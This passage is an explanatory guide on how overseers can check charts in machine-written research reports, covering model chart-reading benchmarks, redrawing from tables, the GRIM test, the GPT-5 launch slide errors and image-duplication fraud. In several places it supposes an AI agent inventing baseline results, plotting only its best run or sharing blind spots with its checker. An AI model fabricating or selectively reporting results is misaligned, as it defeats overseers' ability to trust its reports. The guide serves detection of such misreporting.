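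To check a caption, the overseer can cover it, describe the chart in a sentence and compare the two. For the invented chart, a fair sentence is "The new method solved 148 of 200 tasks and the baseline solved 142." A caption such as "Our memory module substantially improves performance" goes well beyond that. "Substantially" is a judgement about size, and "improves" implies that the lead isn't luck. Crediting the memory module is a claim about cause, which needs at least a comparison with the same method without the module.

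### Questions for the figure's author

These questions apply whether the author is a person or an AI agent, although an agent's answers also need checking against its logs.

1. **How many times did you run each method?** The answer should include pilot runs and crashes, and give the number for the baseline separately.
2. **Which results did you leave out, and when did you decide to?** This covers runs, baselines, tasks, dates and outliers. If the author chose after seeing the scores, ask for a chart with everything in it.
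3. **What do the error bars show?** A complete answer names the quantity, the number of results behind it and what varied between them. "Standard error over five runs on the same 200 tasks" is enough. If there are no error bars, ask for the results for each task and a confidence interval for the difference.
4. **Which claims in the caption go beyond the chart?** The author should either point to the evidence for each one or delete it.

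## Using a model to read or screen charts

Reading the axes, error bars and caption of one chart takes a few minutes, and a machine-written paper can easily contain a dozen charts. An obvious shortcut is to give them to a multimodal model. How well that works depends on which of three jobs the model has to do:

- *Reading an honest chart.* The overseer asks what the baseline scored, and nothing in the design gets in the way.
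- *Answering correctly despite a distortion.* The overseer asks how much better the new method is, and the axis starts at 70%.
- *Screening.* The overseer hands over the chart without mentioning any problem, and the model has to say whether it misleads.

In the published tests, models read ordinary, undistorted charts well but give many more wrong answers about distorted ones. When they screen charts, they flag so many sound ones as misleading that their judgments are hard to use.

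### Reading honest charts

CharXiv, a widely used test, has questions about 2,323 charts from research papers. Some ask about basic elements of a chart, and others, called reasoning questions, require the model to combine several parts of it. Models have nearly solved the public version. Mercor, which publishes AI leaderboards, lists a top score of 95.3%. According to jc-aiwiki, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.9% on the reasoning questions without tools and 93.5% with them.

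Because those questions are public, models may have seen them in training. Mercor also runs an extended version with held-out questions. On that version, GPT-5.5's score drops from 94.6% to 82.7%, which raises its error rate from about 5% to 17%. Qwen 3.8-Max drops from 94.1% to 82.9%. Memorised answers may not explain the whole drop, since the new questions may also be harder. An overseer's charts are new to the model, so the lower score is probably the better guide.

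Specialist charts are harder still. Surge AI's Chartography benchmark uses charts from professional work, such as survival curves in medicine and contour maps in engineering. Models must estimate values that have no printed label or trace features that overlap. The best model scored 45% when the benchmark came out. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, gives 73.4% for Fable 5.2, 72.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra, all without tools. These gaps are too small to choose a model by. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 64.4% on the same page and 66.3% on the leaderboard in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. Progress has been fast, but the best models still get more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

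Small error rates add up over a whole report. If a model gets each reading right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 54% chance of getting 20 out of 20 readings right.

Asking a model the same question again catches only errors that vary between attempts. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, asked three models 53 questions about 12 charts, 120 times each, with the answer options in different orders. GPT-5.2 Pro got 91% right and Gemini 3 Flash 94%, and on most questions they beat the general public. Yet GPT-5.2 Pro never found the extreme value in a stacked area chart, a question that 97% of people get right. It also got a comparison on a map right about 1% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may not make these mistakes, but when a model is this consistently wrong, repeating the question 120 times would only make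 an overseer more confident in the wrong answer.

The best model overall may be the wrong one for a particular chart. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 abilities but trailed Qwen 3.8-Max at perceiving colour, the main skill needed to read a heat map.

### Answering despite a distortion

In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models questions about 143 misleading charts, which covered 17 kinds of problem, and 124 non-misleading ones. On average, the models answered about 50% of questions correctly for the non-misleading charts and 26.4% for the misleading ones, where guessing would have scored 25.6%.

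Those 19 models date from 2023 and 2024, so the averages are out of date. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 39.9% on misleading charts and 71.8% on honest ones. GPT-5, released in 2025 and the strongest model Tonglet and colleagues tried, scored 55.9% and 89.5%. Both scores rose by about 17 points, and the gap between them stayed at a little over 30. GPT-5 seems to read charts better in general but to be just as affected by distortions. Published chart scores for the models of late 2026 are mostly for honest charts, so it is hard to tell whether those models have closed the gap.

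Models that average near chance on misleading charts may be falling for the distortion rather than guessing. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced Misleading ChartQA, a benchmark of 3,026 multiple-choice questions, each with one wrong option that matches what the distortion suggests. The paper tested 16 models on 605 of the questions. The best, InternVL2.5-78B, got 47.95% right and chose the misleading option 32% of the time. That option made up 61% of its errors, compared with about a third expected from random guessing. The pattern was clearest for scales that run in an unusual direction, where models on average got 24% right and chose the misleading option 67% of the time.

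Another test is whether a distortion changes a model's answer. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, drew 800 charts twice, once honestly and once with one of eight distortions. They asked ten models the same neutral question about both versions, with answers on a seven-point scale, and collected over 16,000 responses. An upside-down axis significantly changed the answers of all ten models, a stretched or squashed line chart those of nine, and a cut axis those of seven.

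Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most robust models, though three of the eight distortions affected it. It pointed out the upside-down axis in 79 of 100 charts, which none of the open models managed. Cut axes had no significant effect on three small open models, but that doesn't necessarily mean they read the charts well, because a model that gives nearly the same answer for every bar chart would get the same result.

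Models sometimes answer questions about misleading charts correctly because they already know the answer. The models Tonglet and colleagues tested did better on real charts (34.7%) than on charts of invented data. For 22 of the real charts, a model could answer the question from general knowledge. GPT-4o got 77% of these right with the chart and 50% without it. A model can't recall the results of an experiment that an agent has just run, so the scores on invented data are more relevant to an overseer.

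Models and people also tend to be misled by different kinds of chart. When charts showed values as areas, models answered only 7.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 91.5% for people. When charts had dual axes, models did better, with 35.5% correct compared with 16.1% for people. These numbers are rough because there were only five charts of the first kind and eight of the second, but they are still a good reason for an overseer to glance at the charts a model has passed.

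### Answering from a table or a redrawn chart

Tonglet and colleagues tried six ways to help three small models with misleading charts. Two of them worked, and both start by having the model copy the chart's values into a table. In *table-based answering*, a text-only model then answers the question from the table and never sees the chart. In *redrawing*, the text-only model writes Matplotlib code that plots the table again, and the original model answers from the new chart. These are the percentages of correct answers:

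| Model | Charts | Original chart | Table only | Redrawn chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2VL-7B | Misleading | 22.4 | 42.0 | 32.2 |
| | Honest | 48.4 | 41.1 | 46.0 |
| Ovis1.6-9B | Misleading | 24.5 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| | Honest | 56.5 | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Misleading | 23.8 | 44.1 | 25.9 |
| | Honest | 57.3 | 52.4 | 52.4 |

(The paper's main text gives the largest gain as 19.6 points, because its tables disagree slightly about the scores for the original charts.)

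The invented bar chart, with an axis from 70% to 75%, shows why this works. To fill in the table, the model only has to line up the top of each bar with the axis, which gives 71 and 74. The text-only model then compares those two numbers rather than two bars, one four times as tall as the other. A table has no axis to cut or turn upside down. Redrawing helps because Matplotlib by default starts bars at zero, spaces tick marks evenly and makes values increase upwards.

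The four aids that produced no significant improvement all left the original chart in view. They added a warning that named the actual distortion in each chart, a description of the axes, the extracted table, or the table and axes together. When models had both the table and the chart, they relied on the chart. An overseer who wants an answer based on the numbers should therefore give the model the table without the chart.

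Both successful methods depend on copying the chart's data into a table, which some distortions disrupt. Tonglet and colleagues checked InternVL2.5-8B's tables by hand and found that 81% were right for charts with cut axes, 15% for upside-down axes, 8% for 3D charts and none for dual axes. Even a correct table lacks any data the chart leaves out, such as the other four runs if the agent plotted only the best of five.

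Copying can also hide mismatches between a chart's bars and their labels. When the two didn't match, 86% of the tables were right, usually because the model copied the printed numbers. If an image model draws a bar at 79% and labels it 74%, the table will list 74%, and the bar in the redrawn chart will match its label.

On honest charts, table-based answering cost 5 to 9 points, because copying introduced errors where there had been no problem to solve. Redrawing cost 2 to 5 points, which wasn't statistically significant. If a method gains $g$ points on misleading charts and loses $c$ points on honest ones, it pays off only when the share of misleading charts is above

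$$\frac{c}{g+c}.$$

With table-based answering, this figure is 19% for InternVL2.5-8B, 27% for Qwen2VL-7B and 37% for Ovis1.6-9B. Few overseers will face a set of charts with so many misleading ones, so it makes more sense to use the method on charts that already look suspicious than on all of them.

A stronger model may not need these methods. With GPT-5-mini, table-based answering lowered accuracy by 9.1 points on misleading charts and 20.1 on honest ones, and redrawing made little difference. But GPT-5-mini only produced the tables, and a much weaker text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered from them. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how a strong model would do when answering from its own table, which is how an overseer would normally use the method now.

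Redrawing also gets harder with complicated figures. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models lose about half their performance* describes RealChart2Code, a benchmark in which 14 models recreated charts of real data. Even the top models lost nearly half their performance on complex figures with several parts, compared with simpler tests. Redrawing such a figure one panel at a time is probably safer. If the results file is available, the overseer should have the chart plotted from that instead.

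### Screening and false alarms

Blasilli and Angelini (2026), in *True (VIS) Lies*, showed 16 models 2,336 Twitter posts with charts about COVID-19, taken from Lisnic and colleagues' collection. Half of the posts were misleading. The prompt said the chart might or might not be misleading and asked the model to decide, without listing any errors. This is easier than pure screening, where the prompt doesn't mention that a chart might be misleading.

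GPT-5.4, the best of the 16, flagged 86% of the misleading posts. But only 56% of the posts it flagged were misleading, which means that it also flagged about 67% of the harmless ones. Gemma 3 flagged almost everything. To summarise performance, Blasilli and Angelini use the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

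where $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of correct and false alarms, $TN$ is the number of harmless posts that the model passed, and $FN$ is the number of misleading posts that it missed. A perfect screener scores 1 and a coin flip scores about 0. The 16 models scored between 0.04 and 0.23.

False alarms are a bigger problem when misleading charts are rarer. Suppose 10 of an overseer's 100 charts are misleading, and GPT-5.4 performs as it did on the posts. It would flag about 9 of the misleading charts and 60 of the others. The overseer would still have to check 69 charts, and would probably miss one or two misleading ones among the 31 the model didn't flag.

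Some of these false alarms may be fair criticism, since the people who rated posts for Lisnic and colleagues hardly agreed on how deceptive they were. But the models' explanations don't help to tell good alarms from bad ones. They were much the same for misleading and harmless posts. When models had to say how a post misled, most of them blamed the selection of data, whatever the real error was. The study's 11 visualisation experts, who knew the error in each chart, gave quite different accounts of design errors and reasoning errors. (The experts didn't have to find the misleading posts, so there is no human detection score to compare with.)

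Telling the model which errors to look for may help. Seto and colleagues cite several studies in which strong guidance of this kind improved detection. In their own experiment, however, models given a long list of distortions to look for also reported ones that weren't there. The prompt named and defined each distortion, asked for every one that applied, and allowed an empty answer. The test used 2,855 charts from Misleading ChartQA and 285 from which the researchers had removed the distortion. On the 285 corrected charts, Claude Opus 4.5 reported 250 nonexistent distortions, GPT-5.2 Pro 418 and Gemini 3 Flash 625, or between 0.9 and 2.2 per chart.

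The most common false report overall was that something in the chart was too small, which is largely a matter of opinion. Claude's most common false report was cherry-picking, which nobody can establish from a chart without knowing what data it leaves out. Giving a model a long list of possible faults, some of them vague, may make it more likely to report one.

A model that reads charts well may still miss distortions. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the three at naming the real distortions, although it had the lowest score on the reading test, 80%. The marking script rejected some of its answers on that test because they included long explanations. The two models that did best on one of Tonglet and colleagues' sets of misleading charts were among the worst on a standard test of charts that aren't misleading. A high CharXiv or Chartography score is therefore a weak reason to trust a model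 to screen charts.

Having the model locate the misleading part of the chart before it answers has had mixed results. A pipeline that Chen and colleagues built to do this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 from 34% to 43%, but raised the best model's accuracy only from 47.95% to 48.77%.

For some distortions, a simple rule works better than any model. One such rule is that the value axis of a bar chart must start at zero. Programs called linters apply these rules, but they work only with particular plotting tools or a few types of chart. An overseer who has the plotting script can apply the axis rule without a linter.

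### Shared blind spots

Research agents such as The AI Scientist already use models to check their own charts. The model that checks a chart may miss the errors made by the model that produced it, because the two are the same model or had similar training.

Models tend to fail on the same tasks, often for the same reason. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on everyday visual tasks by cause. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. In an earlier round of *HumanSightBench*, eight models from different families all failed 461 of the 2,876 items in all three runs. Even if each model failed half of the items, with independent errors all eight would have failed only about 11. Some of the items are hard for every model, but the overseer still has a problem, because a second model is likely to misread a chart that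 the first one misread.

A second checker adds less if it misses the same distortions as the first. If each misses 20% of distortions, 4% get past both when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they miss the same ones.

In Misleading ChartQA, GPT-4o was better at producing misleading charts than at reading them correctly. It generated variations on experts' original charts and questions, with instructions to preserve each distortion. A separate GPT-4o module checked the results before people reviewed them. When GPT-4o later answered the questions without being told about the distortions, it got 35% right.

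None of these studies compared how well a model checks its own charts with how well it checks another model's, so the size of the problem is unknown. Using a checker from a different company is an easy precaution. Giving the checker different material, such as the plotting script, probably helps more, because the model can read the axis limits from a line like `plt.ylim(70, 75)` instead of having to detect them in the image.

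### Asking for values instead of a verdict

"Is this chart misleading?" is a poor question to ask a model. A "yes" is likely to be a false alarm, a "no" could be a miss, and neither gives the overseer anything to verify. It is better to ask about particular distortions and to require numbers or names that the overseer can check against the chart in a few seconds. For a bar chart, the instructions could be:

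```
Answer from the chart alone. Write "cannot tell" if you can't read something.

1. What are the lowest and highest numbers on the vertical axis?
2. Do the numbers increase upwards, and are the steps between them equal?
3. Is there a second vertical axis? If so, which data use it?
4. What value does the top of each bar reach on the axis?
5. What do the error bars show, according to the chart or its caption?
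```

The overseer can then calculate the lie factor from the first and fourth answers. Cropping or covering any numbers printed on the bars helps with the fourth question, since the model may otherwise copy them. If the model reads a bar as 79 and the hidden label is 74, either the bar doesn't match its label or the model misread it, and the overseer can find out which by measuring the bar with a ruler.

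Cherry-picking and missing runs don't belong on this list, because the picture doesn't contain the answer. Those questions are for the chart's author.

An overseer who plans to rely on a model for many charts should test it first. An easy way is to use a plotting program to chart 20 tables of results, each once honestly and once with a distortion, and then ask the model the same questions about each of the 40 charts in a separate session. The honest versions are needed because a model that flags every chart would otherwise get a perfect score. A model that catches all 20 distortions could still miss up to about 14% of them in general (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), and the result applies only to the types of chart and distortion in the test.

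## Comparing a figure with its numbers

Once the overseer knows what values a chart draws, the next job is to compare them with the numbers it is supposed to show. A mismatch between the two is easier to prove than a design distortion, because nobody has to judge how misleading it is. The overseer can look for one in four steps, from the quickest to the slowest:

1. Compare the drawn sizes with the printed labels.
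2. Compare the labels with the text, captions and tables.
3. Compare all of these with the source data.
4. Redraw the chart from the source data with plain default settings, and put the two versions side by side.

The first step often takes only a glance. On any axis that increases upwards, a bigger number needs a taller bar. If the axis starts at zero, the heights must also have the same ratio as the labels. If it starts somewhere else, or the overseer can't tell where, three bars are enough for a check. For heights $h_1, h_2, h_3$ and labels $v_1, v_2, v_3$, any axis with even steps gives

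$$\frac{h_1-h_2}{h_2-h_3}=\frac{v_1-v_2}{v_2-v_3},$$

because the starting point cancels out of each difference.

### The GPT-5 launch slides

FlowingData, a website about data visualisation, describes two slides from OpenAI's August 2025 livestream introducing GPT-5 in which the bar heights visibly didn't match their labels. The first slide compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The bar for OpenAI's older model o3, labelled 69.1%, was the same height as the bar for GPT-4o, labelled 30.8%. GPT-5's bar for 52.8%, its score without extended reasoning, was taller than both. The second slide showed how often models misrepresented their work on coding tasks. GPT-5's bar, labelled 50.0%, was shorter than o3's, labelled 47.4%.

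These contradictions prove that each slide had an error, but not whether the bar or the label was wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) puts GPT-5 at 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified and o3 at 69.1%, which supports the first slide's labels. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the main launch post, describes GPT-5 as less deceptive than o3 "across the board". That can't be right if GPT-5's rate was 50.0% and o3's was 47.4%, so the label on the second slide looks suspicious.

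The other bars on the second slide support the same conclusion. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*, o3's bar for coding was about three times as tall as GPT-5's, while another pair of bars, for 9% and 86.7%, were in proportion. If o3's bar was drawn correctly, the height of GPT-5's bar matched a value of about 16%.

OpenAI's published results show whether the bar or the label was wrong on each slide. A table in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives coding deception rates of 0.17 for GPT-5 and 0.47 for o3. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI's corrected chart gives 16.5% for GPT-5. That is about 0.35 times o3's 47.4%, so GPT-5's bar on the coding deception slide was plausible and its label was wrong. On the first slide, the o3 label matches OpenAI's results table, so the o3 bar was wrong.

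An overseer who always trusted the printed number would therefore have been right about one slide and wrong about the other. The wrong label made GPT-5 look worse at avoiding deception than it was, although Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* describes the graphs as making it look better.

The first slide exaggerated GPT-5's lead over o3. Landymore reports in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors* that the bar for 52.8% was nearly twice as tall as o3's bar for 69.1%. A bar for 52.8% should be 1.7 times as tall as one for 30.8%, so perhaps only o3's bar was out of scale, drawn at about the height for 30.8%. If so, GPT-5's real lead of 5.8 points looked like 44 points.

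Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed mistakes by tired people working late. Some commentators suspected that GPT-5 had made the charts, but no evidence shows that any model did. A plotting program with the right table would be very unlikely to draw bars like these, but a person adjusting shapes by hand or an image model might, so we can't tell from the slides alone whether a model made the charts.

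### Reading values off an image

If a chart has no printed values, or the overseer wants to test the ones it has, someone has to measure it. The overseer picks two tick marks with known values $v_1$ and $v_2$ and notes their positions $y_1$ and $y_2$, in pixels or millimetres. A bar whose top is at position $y$ then has the value

$$v = v_1 + (v_2-v_1)\,\frac{y-y_1}{y_2-y_1}.$$

On a log scale, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values, so the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 is about 316, not 550.

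The measurement error is easy to estimate in advance. If an axis from 0 to 100% is 800 pixels tall, each pixel represents 0.125 points, so misplacing the top of a bar by two pixels changes the reading by a quarter of a point. If the same axis is printed 10 centimetres tall and measured with a ruler, an error of half a millimetre changes the reading by half a point. Either method is precise enough to show that a bar labelled 74% reaches 79%. An axis from 70% to 75% exaggerates the difference between bars, but it makes them easier to measure, because each pixel represents less than a hundredth of a point. On a log axis that covers four powers of ten in 800 pixels, a two-pixel error changes any value by about 2.3%.

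Tools such as WebPlotDigitizer calculate the values in a chart after the user marks known points on the axes and clicks on each bar or dot. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, interviewed five people with experience of this work. All five mainly used interactive tools, which they found tedious but trusted because they could see which mark each value came from. Stacked bars can cause errors, because clicking on the top of an upper segment gives the height of the stack up to that point. The user has to subtract the height of the segments below.

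People who extract values this way still get some of them wrong. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) cites a study in which two people took data from the figures of medical trials. With software, their values agreed with the researchers' own data 75% and 73% of the time, compared with 66% and 69% when they estimated by eye. They also took 47% less time with the software.

Multimodal models are much faster, and the best ones are now fairly accurate. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on figures from 1,066 biology preprints whose authors had published the underlying data. Each of the 1,119 questions asked for one plotted value. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 87.5% of its answers within 5% of the true value and 73.8% within 2%.

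For an overseer, 5% is a wide margin. If the true score is 74%, any reading from 70.3% to 77.7% counts as correct, including some below the baseline's 71%. An overseer relying on such a reading might catch a bar that is 5 points too tall, but can't confirm a three-point lead.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models often give the value of a nearby tick mark instead of the value between ticks. In one chart, the last labelled tick was 4 and the bar clearly extended past it, to 4.99. Eight of the 16 models answered exactly 4. Log axes also caused frequent errors. One answer was 300 when the true value was about 253, even though the two points are close together on the axis.

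Extracting a whole table from a chart can go wrong in more ways than reading one value. On six common types of synthetic chart, Carstensen reports scores from 79.1% to 96.0% for nine general models, and 74.3% for DePlot, an older model built for the task. The score allows a 5% error and doesn't depend on which label a number is attached to, so a table would lose no marks for swapping the new method's result with the baseline's. Accuracy also varied with the type of chart in an earlier round of tests, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 93.9% on those six types and 71.8% on twelve others.

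He et al. found that the models they tested usually got the rows and columns right but struggled with the values when the chart had no printed labels. A wrong value in a tidy table is harder for an overseer to notice than a missing row. It makes sense to have a model read all the charts in a report, then measure by hand any bar where the model's reading and the label differ by more than a few percent.

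### Percentages that can't occur

A reader can spot some mismatches from the printed number alone. If a method attempts 200 tasks once each, its score is a whole number of tasks divided by 200, so the possible scores are half a percentage point apart. Solving 147 tasks gives 73.5% and solving 148 gives 74.0%, so a score of 73.7% is impossible.

Nick Brown and James Heathers published this check in 2017 as the GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means. Suppose a report gives a mean or proportion $M$, rounded to $D$ decimal places and based on $N$ whole-number results. Then the total $S$ must be a whole number with

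$$\left(M-\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10^{-D}\right)N \;\le\; S \;<\; \left(M+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10^{-D}\right)N.$$

For 73.7%, $M$ is 0.737, $D$ is 3 and $N$ is 200. The total would have to lie between 147.3 and 147.5, but there is no whole number in that range.

A failure proves that the percentage, the number of tasks or the assumed way of scoring is wrong, but it doesn't show which. The agent might have mistyped 73.5%, or dropped two tasks that timed out, since 146 out of 198 is 73.7%. It might also have averaged five runs, since 737 successes in 1,000 attempts is exactly 73.7%. The overseer should ask for the count and the total before suspecting anything worse. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of methods for finding anomalies in psychology, attributes most impossible averages to carelessness and few to dishonesty.

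The test can easily produce a false accusation, as it would with the GPT-5 scores. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. With one try per task, solving 357 gives 74.8% and solving 358 gives 75.1%, so GPT-5's 74.9% would be impossible, and so would o3's 69.1%. But OpenAI explains in the system card that it averages four tries per task, and the resulting 1,908 attempts can produce any percentage with one decimal place.

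Scientists have made the same mistake in public. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) recounts a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic concluded that several averages were impossible, assuming that each participant had given one whole-number rating. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those averages possible.

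The rounding rule can also decide whether an average passes the test. The same commentary counts an average of 5.67, from a trial with 40 cancer patients per group, as a narrow failure. The nearest possible value is 227/40, or 5.675, which would normally round up to 5.68. *GRIM*, a guide to the scrutiny software for running the test, describes a more lenient default that accepts rounding in either direction, so 5.67 would pass. *Statistical heartburn* applied the test with equal caution to four articles from Brian Wansink's Cornell Food and Brand Lab.

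Passing the test proves less than failing it. By the formula in scrutiny's guide, the chance that a random number fails is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{10^D-N}{10^D}\right).$$

With 200 tasks and percentages given to one decimal place, one made-up score in five would pass the test. If the agent rounds to whole percentages, every score passes, so the test can't help decide between 74% and 71%. It works best when there are few tasks and the scores have more decimal places than the number of tasks justifies.

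### Recomputing and redrawing

An overseer who has the source data no longer has to guess from pixels or possible totals. When Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent the source tables instead of the figures, its accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.4% and the cost fell by 72%.

For the invented comparison, a few lines are enough to recalculate the scores from the 400 recorded passes and failures and draw them again:

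```
rows = pd.read_csv("results.csv")
groups = rows.groupby("method")["passed"]
print(groups.agg(["sum", "count"]))
(100 * groups.mean()).plot.bar()
```

The third line should print 148 out of 200 for the new method and 142 out of 200 for the baseline. The counts are worth the extra line because a total of 198 would show that two tasks are missing, which a percentage would not. The last line draws plain bars from zero. For a line chart, the overseer should set the axis range by hand, because Matplotlib's default fits it to the data.

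It is best to write this code from scratch, or have a different model write it, since rerunning the agent's own script would repeat any mistake in it. The overseer can then compare the two charts bar by bar, ignoring differences in colour. If a bar's height differs, the agent may have left out some rows, used an older file or edited the picture after plotting it.

Redrawing a published figure is often harder, because it may be unclear how to get from its data to the plot. The pipeline that built PlotGround screened 22,541 figure panels from papers with spreadsheets attached, and accepted only 3,894 (17%) as ones it could reliably reconstruct and use. It rejected panels for reasons such as ambiguous columns or a calculation that needed specialist knowledge. It also rejected panels with exact values printed on them, because they would have made the benchmark too easy, so the 17% understates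 how many panels someone could redraw. An overseer can avoid most of these problems by asking an agent for the exact table it plotted as well as the raw results.

PlotGround reports 8 figures whose plotted values disagreed with their source data, found while checking its questions by hand. This count doesn't show how common such mismatches are in science, because the pipeline had already discarded questions where its reading of the figure was at least 15% away from the source value. That step probably removed the biggest mismatches.

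### When everything matches

A figure can pass all four steps even if someone invented its source data. Suppose the agent never ran the baseline and wrote 200 made-up results into the file, 142 of them passes. The bar would still match its label, the label would match the text, 71.0% would be a possible score, and the redrawn chart would be identical. The overseer needs the run logs to catch this.

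Comparing a chart with its data file also won't show whether the data were selected. If the agent saved only the best of five runs, `results.csv` accurately records that run, and the chart matches it.

OpenAI's corrected SWE-bench chart has a milder version of the problem. The bars now match the labels, but the scores leave out 23 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI lists these tasks and says their solutions did not reliably pass on its infrastructure. PC Gamer reports that some observers were suspicious because GPT-5's 74.9% was only just ahead of the 74.5% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 would have scored about 71.5% on the full test if it had failed all 23 tasks and about 76.1% if it had solved them all, so redrawing the chart can't show which model would have come out ahead.

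## Checking for reused, altered or invented images

An overseer can compare a chart with its table of results, but a photograph or micrograph usually has no such table because the image is itself the measurement. Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026) quotes Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist known for finding faulty images, describing the photos in a paper as proof that the experiment happened. If someone pastes in the wrong photo, or a model redraws part of it, all the numbers in the report can still be consistent.

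Most known cases involve human scientists, but an AI agent that assembles figures from a folder of micrographs could make many of the same mistakes.

### Duplicated images in biology papers

A western blot is a laboratory test that shows proteins as dark bands, with one column (a lane) for each sample. In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) looked for reused images in 20,621 papers that mentioned western blots, published in 40 journals from 1995 to 2014. Bik checked the photographic images by eye, including micrographs and photos of plants and animals. When something seemed wrong, she adjusted the colours in an ordinary image viewer to see it better. Casadevall and Fang then independently checked the papers she had picked out. A paper counted only if all three agreed, which they did for 90.4% of those papers.

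They found inappropriate duplications in 782 papers, or 3.8%, and classified each paper by its most serious problem:

- *Simple duplication* (29.4% of the 782): the same image appears twice and supposedly shows two different experiments. This often happened with loading controls, which are bands that show whether each lane received the same amount of protein.
- *Duplication with repositioning* (45.5%): two images overlap, but one is shifted, rotated or mirrored.
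- *Duplication with alteration* (25.1%): someone has copied bands or cells within an image, or covered part of it with a patch.

A scientist can easily insert the same file twice by accident. Bik and colleagues thought the other two kinds were somewhat more likely to be misconduct, since they take conscious effort. But repositioning can also be innocent, if a scientist takes several overlapping photos of one slide and mislabels them. Whether or not the reuse was deliberate, the overseer can't treat one photo as evidence for two experiments.

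The 3.8% probably understates how common bad data are in these papers. The researchers didn't compare images between papers or examine graphs, and they don't know how many duplications they missed. Later surveys have found higher rates. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* lists 6.1% for the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, 16% for *Toxicology Reports* and over 25% for *Bioengineered*, and adds its own figure of 40% for animal research on one type of stroke. These surveys covered very different sets of papers, so they don't show whether the problem is getting worse.

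Authors who publish one paper with duplicated images have often published others. Bik and colleagues took 559 of the problematic papers and checked other papers by their first and last authors. In 38.8% of cases, they found at least one more paper with duplicated images. So an overseer who finds one duplicated image should check the rest of that author's images. This probably applies to AI agents as well, because a bug in the code that assembles one figure may affect all the agent's figures.

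The rate ranged across journals from 0.3% of papers in the *Journal of Cell Biology* to 12.4% in the *International Journal of Oncology*. The *Journal of Cell Biology* was already inspecting images before publication, which suggests that careful inspection works. Differences in the number of images per paper may also explain some of the gap.

### Identical noise in different experiments

Plots of measurements can contain duplicates too. Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported spectacular results with organic materials, including superconductors and single-molecule transistors. Other groups could not reproduce them. In 2002, Lydia Sohn of Princeton University noticed identical noise in two of his experiments done at very different temperatures. Schön told the editors of *Nature* that he had submitted the same graph twice by accident. Paul McEuen of Cornell University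 then found the same noise in a paper about a third experiment.

Noise is the random jitter in a measurement. Two experiments can easily produce the same trend, but the jitter should be different each time. Suppose that the noise at each point is equally likely to land on any of $k$ distinguishable levels. Two independent curves with $n$ points then have identical noise with probability

$$k^{-n}.$$

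With 10 levels and 20 points, that is one in $10^{20}$.

Bell Labs appointed a committee, which examined 24 allegations against Schön and found misconduct in 16 (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*). Schön had deleted almost all of his raw data, reportedly because his computer lacked memory, and no working devices were left to test. But drafts of his papers still contained the numbers behind the plots.

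Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes how a committee investigating the physicist checked a figure that plotted the electrical resistance of a plastic, polythiophene, under four conditions. When the committee divided one curve by 3.96, the result matched another curve at all but one point. According to the American Physical Society (APS), even the smallest bumps from random noise matched.

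An overseer who has the numbers can run the same test by dividing one column by the other. If the result is constant across dozens of noisy points, the two columns almost certainly come from the same data. In AI research, the explanation is often innocent. Two training runs with the same random seed can produce identical curves if the setting the agent meant to change had no effect. Even then, the second curve provides no evidence about the new setting.

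Data can also be suspiciously clean. The committee estimated that Schön would have needed about 5,000 measurements to make one of his results as precise as he reported. He also admitted replacing some real data with a mathematical function. He told the committee, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better," and maintained that he had observed the effects.

### The ruler in the New England Journal of Medicine

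In April 2026, a much more innocent attempt to tidy up a figure led to a retraction. *The New England Journal of Medicine* had published a photo of black casts taken from the airways of an 87-year-old man with lung damage from a forest fire. A tape measure along the top of the photo showed the size of the casts.

Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026) reports that a commenter on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers, noticed that the tape measure shown in the case study oddly started at 30 or 40. The numbers after that didn't count up properly either. The commenter could read only 1, 3, 4 and 9, with several illegible marks in between.

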